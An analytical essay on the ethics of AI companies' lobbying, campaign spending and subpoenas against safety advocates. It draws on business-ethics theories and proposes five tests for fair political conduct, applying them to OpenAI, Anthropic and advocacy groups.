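Researchers should also compare each month with the same month a year earlier, because state sessions follow an annual calendar. They should track bills on deepfakes or algorithmic discrimination, which the network hadn't singled out, to see whether legislators had lost interest in AI altogether. They should record how strict each bill was, because a sponsor who removes audits or a release ban may have given in without dropping the bill. If fear was the cause, sponsorship among legislators running again should recover after the midterms made the threat look weaker.

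Legislative drafting offices have even better evidence, because legislators often ask them to write bills that are never introduced. The requests are usually confidential, but an office could publish how many it received on AI safety and how many became bills, without naming anyone. A sudden rise in abandoned drafts after November 2025 would be one of the few visible signs that legislators were dropping bills before introducing them.

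An anonymous survey could ask about motives more directly. Few politicians would admit that a super PAC frightened them, so researchers could use a list experiment, which doesn't require anyone to admit it. Half the legislators would see four ordinary reasons for abandoning a bill, such as a lack of time, and say only how many had applied to them. The other half would see the same four reasons plus fear of outside election spending. If the averages were 1.5 and 1.7, about 20 percent of legislators had probably dropped a bill partly out of that fear. The survey would need several hundred replies, because with only 150 legislators in each half, a difference of 0.2 could easily be chance.

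*Political Participation and Civic Courage* (2013) used a survey experiment to test whether disclosure rules deter political donors. The 2011 internet survey asked potential donors for private information if they gave more than $1, $50 or $100. The results supported the theory that disclosure rules with low thresholds discourage small contributions. A similar experiment could ask people whether they would donate to an AI watchdog, or speak to it in confidence, after telling half of them that a company had subpoenaed its records. Hypothetical answers may not match behaviour, but they would give some idea of how many donors and sources a group like The Midas Project loses without ever hearing from them.

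Most state legislatures begin new sessions in January 2027. A survey before then would reach legislators while they are choosing their next bills and can still remember why they dropped the last ones.

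## Should AI developers hold to stricter limits than the law sets?

A developer can legally spend millions of dollars to defeat the legislator who wrote a safety bill, or send the bill's supporters a very broad subpoena. Philosophers who study business ethics disagree about how much a company owes beyond obeying the law.

### Obeying the law and no more

The economist Milton Friedman took the most permissive view, arguing in 1970 that managers should make as much money for shareholders as the rules allow. Bennett (2022) points out in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy* that Friedman's essay was partly about democracy. Friedman thought that managers who pursue a wider social purpose are acting as civil servants, and that voters should choose civil servants. He would not have objected to a developer lobbying against SB 1047 to protect its profits, but he would have been more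 suspicious of Anthropic's $40 million for safety advocacy unless the company expected to gain from it.

But Friedman's rules covered "ethical custom" as well as law, and he ruled out deception and fraud. California also forbids lobbyists to deceive state officials about any fact that matters to a bill. So even on Friedman's view, a company may not tell legislators that a bill would jail people for honest mistakes if it knows this is false.

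The account is much weaker when a company helps make the law it promises to obey. If a developer persuades a governor to exempt it from a safety law, its promise to obey that law doesn't restrict what it does.

### Heath's market failures approach

The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that societies let companies seek profit because, under the right conditions, competition between selfish firms leads to an efficient outcome, in which any change that helped one person would hurt another. Those conditions fail when, for example, a factory pollutes without compensating the neighbours it harms. Heath thinks firms should behave as if the conditions held, and so give up profits that depend on such failures.

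In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, Heath lists the duties that follow. A firm must limit the harm it does to outsiders and must not exploit what its customers don't know. It may not create barriers to new competitors, seek tariffs or oppose regulation that corrects market failures. He compares business to football, where a kicker needn't consider how the other team will feel about losing but still may not cheat.

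Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a $700 million safety measure would remove the risk. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the measure is worth its cost. But a developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $500 million and it saves money by leaving the measure out. A law requiring the measure would correct this failure, and Heath's rule on lobbying would forbid the developer to lobby against it.

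If the measure cost $2 billion, the law would do more harm than good and the reason for Heath's rule would no longer apply. Opponents of SB 1047 believed something similar about the bill. So while people disagree about the size of the risk, the rule resolves few disputes about lobbying, and a company can nearly always find an estimate under which the rule allows it to lobby.

Bennett, who is sympathetic to Heath, also argues that a manager who corrects one market failure may make things worse if another remains. An oil cartel, for example, keeps prices too high, but high prices also reduce pollution from burning oil. Safety audits could present a similar problem, because they might prevent a catastrophe but also keep out small competitors that can't afford them. Heath replies that such cases are rare and that pollution and price-fixing are almost always bad, but this is less reassuring for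 a new technology than for oil.

Bennett proposes that managers look to democratic debate, including debate outside government, when their duties are unclear. A developer that followed this advice would treat Encode or The Midas Project as a source of guidance, and would be very reluctant to make it harder for them to criticize the company.

Other critics think Heath chose the wrong foundation. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) argues that in real markets his approach requires either too much of companies or too little. According to *Moving Beyond Market Failure*, a harmful favour that a company wins through politics is a failure of government, not of the market. This correction is fair, since a legislature that grants a bad exemption is also at fault, but it doesn't excuse the company that asked for the exemption.

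### Deliberative lobbying and the OECD's code

Some public health researchers wanted to exclude food and drink companies from health policy because their lobbying undermined it. *Deliberative Lobbying* (Lock and Seele, 2016) instead proposed conditions under which companies could still take part. A company may lobby if it argues its case openly, discloses what it is doing, accepts responsibility for it and aims to solve a public problem. Its lobbying must also be consistent with what it says about its social responsibilities. Under this condition, an AI developer couldn't advertise its safety commitments to customers while quietly lobbying legislators to prevent their enforcement.

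Under this account, OpenAI could criticise any clause of any bill but could not campaign in secret, even for a good cause. Its weakness is that a company whose profits depend on the result has little reason to let itself be persuaded. *Talk Ain't Cheap* (Sabadoz and Singer, 2017) examines the difficulties of applying theories of democratic deliberation to companies.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies and include the United States, has the most detailed code. Its *Recommendation on Principles for Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2010) was the first set of international guidelines on the subject. The revised version, the *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024), is also not legally binding. It is addressed to governments but encourages companies and nonprofits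 to follow it too.

The 2024 code covers much more than meetings with officials. Under it, governments should make lobbyists disclose who finances them, above a reasonable threshold, and any campaigns they run through charities, think tanks, "grassroots movements" or targeted advertisements. Governments should also ensure that a company's lobbying is consistent with its commitments on responsible conduct, and protect people who expose lobbying abuses from intimidation and lawsuits meant to silence them (SLAPPs). Advocacy groups would have to meet the same disclosure rules, so both Public First Action and Build American AI would have to disclose more.

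The code excludes legal advice and representation in court proceedings, so its lobbying rules do little to limit subpoenas. The duty to protect critics from intimidation might still apply, at least when the critic is a group like The Midas Project that investigates how companies influence policy.

Bitonti argues in *From Transparency to Deliberation* that disclosure does little about unequal power. He proposes a register of everyone with an interest in a decision, an online platform where they can answer one another, and a published record of how officials used what they heard. Under this system, Californians could have seen OpenAI's proposed exemption from SB 53 beside Encode's reply to it.

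The four accounts differ on what would make a paid influencer campaign acceptable. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* cites a WIRED report that marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that Chinese AI is a threat. Friedman could accept this campaign if nobody deceived the viewers. Heath would ask whether it was meant to block a rule that corrects a market failure. Lock and Seele's account and the OECD code both require that viewers can find out who paid, even if the claims about China are true.

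### Reasons to expect more of AI developers

None of these accounts was written with AI in mind, and there are four arguments that its developers owe more than other companies do.

Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, say their own products could cause a catastrophe. A toy company that lobbies against a safety rule it thinks pointless may be wrong, but it isn't risking a harm it has warned about. OpenAI and Anthropic can't say the same about severe harm from AI. If they mean their warnings, they have a strong reason not to mislead anyone trying to prevent that harm.

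If the duty rested only on a company's warnings, though, a developer could escape it by saying nothing. The duty should rest on the danger itself, and the warnings should count as evidence that the company knows about it. Meta would then have the same duty as Anthropic if its models were as dangerous.

Developers also know things that regulators don't, such as how a model behaved in unpublished tests. When a lawyer speaks to a judge without the other side present, the American Bar Association's model rules require the lawyer to reveal all the important facts, including unfavourable ones, because nobody else is there to supply them. That rule is a useful guide for a developer's private meeting with a state senator, because the situation is similar and the senator is unlikely to have an expert in the room who knows what the company left out.

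The third argument is that the companies should act in keeping with their stated purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's restructured business are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public benefit alongside profit. While defending its restructuring plan in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its charitable mission had remained its "North Star". It can't reasonably rely on that mission when it wants a regulator's approval and set it aside when it lobbies. Nathan Calvin raised this point when he asked whether OpenAI's subpoenas were consistent with a mission to benefit humanity.

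A final reason for stricter limits is the difference in resources, which Samuel Hammond expects OpenAI's AI lawyers to widen. In the post that thezvi reprinted, he wrote that if there is "even a small risk" of lawsuits becoming contests of computing power, the company "must demo true self-restraint".

The worry is that AI agents could make subpoenas much cheaper to send than to answer. Suppose preparing a subpoena and answering one each cost $10,000. A company that wants to burden 100 critics has to spend $1 million to cost them $1 million. If AI agents cut the cost of preparing each subpoena to $100, the company spends $10,000 and the critics still spend $1 million.

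Critics may get AI lawyers too, since developers sell access to their models, and answering a subpoena would then cost less. Hammond's argument is therefore strongest while a developer keeps its best systems to itself, or while it alone can afford to run thousands of them. Even with an AI lawyer, a charity's director still has to decide whether to trust the advice, and a source who hears about the subpoena may still stop calling. A lawyer or a court clerk must sign each federal subpoena, but this won't slow a company down much if the lawyer signs whatever the AI agents produce.

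These arguments support duties to be candid and to avoid burdening critics. They don't show that a developer must support every safety bill.

### The case against a special duty

Developers can reply that restraint only helps their rivals. If OpenAI stopped lobbying, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz would have more influence, and the law might end up worse. Anthropic used this reasoning to justify its first gift to Public First Action, writing that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards and that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". Leading the Future's donors could cite Anthropic's money to justify their own spending in the same way.

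This is a serious objection to giving up campaign spending, but a weak one to giving up false claims or overbroad subpoenas, because those tactics win a company few votes that it couldn't win with honest arguments. The two campaign networks could also agree to limits together. For example, they might promise that when they attack a candidate because of an AI bill, the advertisement will be about AI. Advertisements are public, so each network could check whether the other was keeping the promise, which would be much harder with private lobbying.

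A judge is very unlikely to hold directors liable for declining to subpoena a charity, because American courts leave directors wide discretion over business decisions. Directors of a public benefit corporation have even more freedom. This weakens another argument against stricter limits, that directors have a duty to the company and can't give up a legal advantage out of kindness. The duty also doesn't cover executives' personal gifts.

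The most worrying reply is that a special duty could silence the people who know most. Opponents could accuse any developer that criticised a bill of betraying its responsibility to the public. SB 1047 improved after Anthropic objected to its enforcement powers and the California Chamber of Commerce found an exemption that made no sense. If companies had kept quiet out of a sense of duty, legislators might have passed a worse bill.

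For this reason, a stricter standard should apply to how a developer argues, not to which side it takes. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as misleading, and if a company's political opponents make that decision, they could easily use the standard as another way to attack it.

### What the developers have promised

OpenAI published its fullest statement about its political conduct, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, on 1 June 2026. The company said it had not given money to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no political committee funded by employees. It also said that no outside group spoke for it, that advocacy groups should not use "tactics like astroturfing", in which a sponsor disguises its campaign as a popular movement, and that OpenAI itself "should be held to a high standard".

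Some employees were pleased. The OpenAI researcher Shantanu Jain said that staff could now show the post to congressional aides, Transformer reported. But most of the post described what OpenAI had done so far. OpenAI promised to be transparent if its approach changed, but did not commit to keeping it. The post also did not mention lawsuits, so nothing in it would stop OpenAI from sending the same subpoenas again. Its objection to astroturfing is hard to reconcile with the children's safety coalition that OpenAI had funded that spring, apparently without the knowledge of some member groups. OpenAI's policy site, *Our approach to public policy*, has since gained sections on direct lobbying, memberships, political committees and 501(c)(4) groups, so critics can at least check it for changes.

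Anthropic has been more willing to use conventional political tools. In April 2026 it formed AnthroPAC, which accepts voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee and gives to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Anthropic also spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) found that the company had spent more in six months than in all of 2025 and had again outspent OpenAI. A limit on lobbying budgets would therefore restrain Anthropic, the developer that most often supports safety bills, at least as much as OpenAI.

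Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced its first gift, it said AI developers should help make the technology benefit the public as well as themselves. The report also said, wrongly, that the money would back candidates who support regulation. Anthropic disclosed that the gift couldn't be used in elections only after Transformer asked whether it broke the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, politicians could believe that the group had $20 million more to spend on elections than it did. Anthropic may not have intended this, but it gained from the mistake. When it gave another $20 million in July, it stated the restriction in the announcement.

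### Changes of position on the bills

OpenAI changed its position on state laws more than Anthropic did. In 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to exempt it from most of SB 53, while Anthropic supported the bill. By July 2026 OpenAI had endorsed Illinois's approach, which adds mandatory outside audits to the kind of reporting California and New York require. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported that even Calvin was pleasantly surprised. Chris Lehane called the new plan "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would try to set a national standard by getting state after state to pass similar laws.

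This was a real concession, because audits cost money and can embarrass a company. It also set OpenAI apart from Build American AI, which had supported the Illinois bill in May but criticised its audit clause. The group warned that audits might become "politicized or ineffective" if the agencies running them lacked expertise, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*.

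In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, and in September it called for mandatory national safety rules. It might have done this because it fears its own models, or because it wants Congress to override stricter state laws. OpenAI could make its motives clearer by saying whether states should be free to go further than the national rules, and whether it would oppose amendments that weakened the national rules.

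Greg Brockman's donations to Leading the Future made the calls for regulation harder to believe. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) noted in October that he had signed a voluntary White House agreement to work with "independent auditors" while the group was spending millions to elect candidates who oppose restrictions. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a campaign group formed to counter Leading the Future, accused some industry leaders of wanting to "pay lip service to regulation". Brockman had written in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". That view is compatible with preferring light rules, but it is harder to reconcile with paying to defeat the legislator who wrote New York's rules.

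### Brockman's second $25 million

In late September 2026 the New York Times reported that Brockman and his wife had backed out of giving Leading the Future a second $25 million. In a message to staff quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he said the network "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He added that the couple had no plans to give more "at this time".

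Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, credited progressives, saying that "the pressure is working" and that they had made the network toxic. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credited OpenAI's staff, drawing on the company's internal Slack messages. Brockman's words fit the second explanation better, since the distraction he mentioned was inside the company.

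If staff did change Brockman's mind about the second donation, employees may be the most effective check on a developer's political conduct, because they are hard to replace and know things that outsiders don't. But Brockman did not say that the attacks on Alex Bores were wrong. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported his decision on 1 October, about a month before the election and more than three months after Bores lost. The network finished the campaign with money left over, so losing the second gift probably changed few races. The loss matters more for 2028, when the network will have to replace one of its largest donors.

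### How outsiders grade the companies

The best-known outside assessment of developers is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The institute collects evidence from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of independent experts gives each company a letter grade in several areas, and the overall grade is the average of these. The first edition, in December 2024, had six areas. Lobbying on safety regulation was one of several items under transparency and communication.

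An average like this gives a company little reason to lobby honestly. If bad lobbying lowered a company's grade in that one area by a full letter, or one point on the usual four-point scale, its overall score would fall by a sixth of a point, roughly half the difference between a B and a B minus. A separate grade for political conduct would be harder to overlook.

The graders also have to decide what counts as good conduct. If they mark a company down for opposing a bill, they are grading its opinions, and a developer with a sound objection loses marks along with one that lied. They could instead check whether the company's statements matched the text of the bill, whether it told the governor the same thing it told the public, and whether it named the groups it paid.

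The institute is not neutral. It supported SB 1047, and OpenAI, which subpoenaed it in October 2025, could reasonably wonder whether it would grade the company fairly after that. The outside panel gives some protection against bias, as does the published evidence, which readers can use to regrade a company themselves. The first edition also graded Elon Musk's xAI below OpenAI, which gives little support to the suspicion that the institute favours him. An assessor that takes no position on bills would still be better placed to grade lobbying.

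### Five tests

The accounts of ethical lobbying overlap enough to suggest a short list of tests for anyone trying to influence AI law:

1. Truthful: the claims match the facts and the text of the bill, and leave out nothing that would reverse their meaning.
2. Disclosed: the audience can find out who is behind the action and who is paying for it.
3. Relevant: the action concerns the policy, or the lawsuit, that supposedly prompted it.
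4. Proportionate: it burdens other people no more than its legitimate purpose requires.
5. Aimed at the argument: it answers what opponents say, instead of making it costly or frightening for them to say it.

The table applies the tests to two companies and two advocacy groups. The protest is by Stop AI, which wants to ban the development of AI more capable than humans. In February 2025 its members blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police arrested several of them.

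| Action | Truthful | Disclosed | Relevant | Proportionate | Aimed at the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI asks Encode for all documents on SB 53 | Makes no factual claim | Yes, to Encode | Only the part about Musk | No | No, it reaches Encode's private strategy |
| Anthropic gives Public First Action its first $20 million | Leaves a false impression uncorrected | The gift at once, its limits only when asked | Yes | Arguable, since opponents had raised more | Yes, under the terms of the gift |
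| The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 | Arguable, since the framework's wording was ambiguous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop AI blocks OpenAI's entrance | Presents a disputed forecast as certain | Yes | Yes | No, it obstructs staff who don't set policy | No, it tries to stop the work |

The Midas Project does best on these tests, partly because publishing an accusation is a mild tactic that the accused can answer in public. OpenAI did much the same when it published its letter to Newsom about SB 53. Critics thought the letter's proposal was terrible, but it was open and relevant, and they could reply to it. Passing most of the tests doesn't mean that the law a company is asking for is a good one.

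Stop AI's defenders might object that blockades have a long history in civil disobedience, and that protesters who accept arrest show how seriously they take the danger. In *Varieties of Deliberation*, Dawkins argues for a wider idea of deliberation that doesn't require charity towards opponents. A noisy demonstration on the pavement could qualify, and it would pass all five tests if its claims were accurate. Blocking a door is different because it puts pressure on a receptionist or a cleaner who has no say over what OpenAI builds, and a protest outside an employee's home would be worse.

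Safety groups have also begun to attack candidates. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million each against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom Leading the Future's network supported, and that both lost. Even harsh advertisements would be relevant if they were about the candidates' positions on AI, but any that focused on another issue because it polled better would deserve the same criticism as the ICE advertisements against Bores.

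The tests are more demanding for some than for others. A false claim is equally false whether a charity or a developer makes it, but a subpoena that would be a minor expense for Meta can be a crisis for a group with one employee. A developer therefore has to consider who will receive it. OpenAI could meet that obligation at little expense by promising that a senior executive who isn't a lawyer will read every request before the company subpoenas a nonprofit again, and that the company will pay the group's reasonable legal costs.
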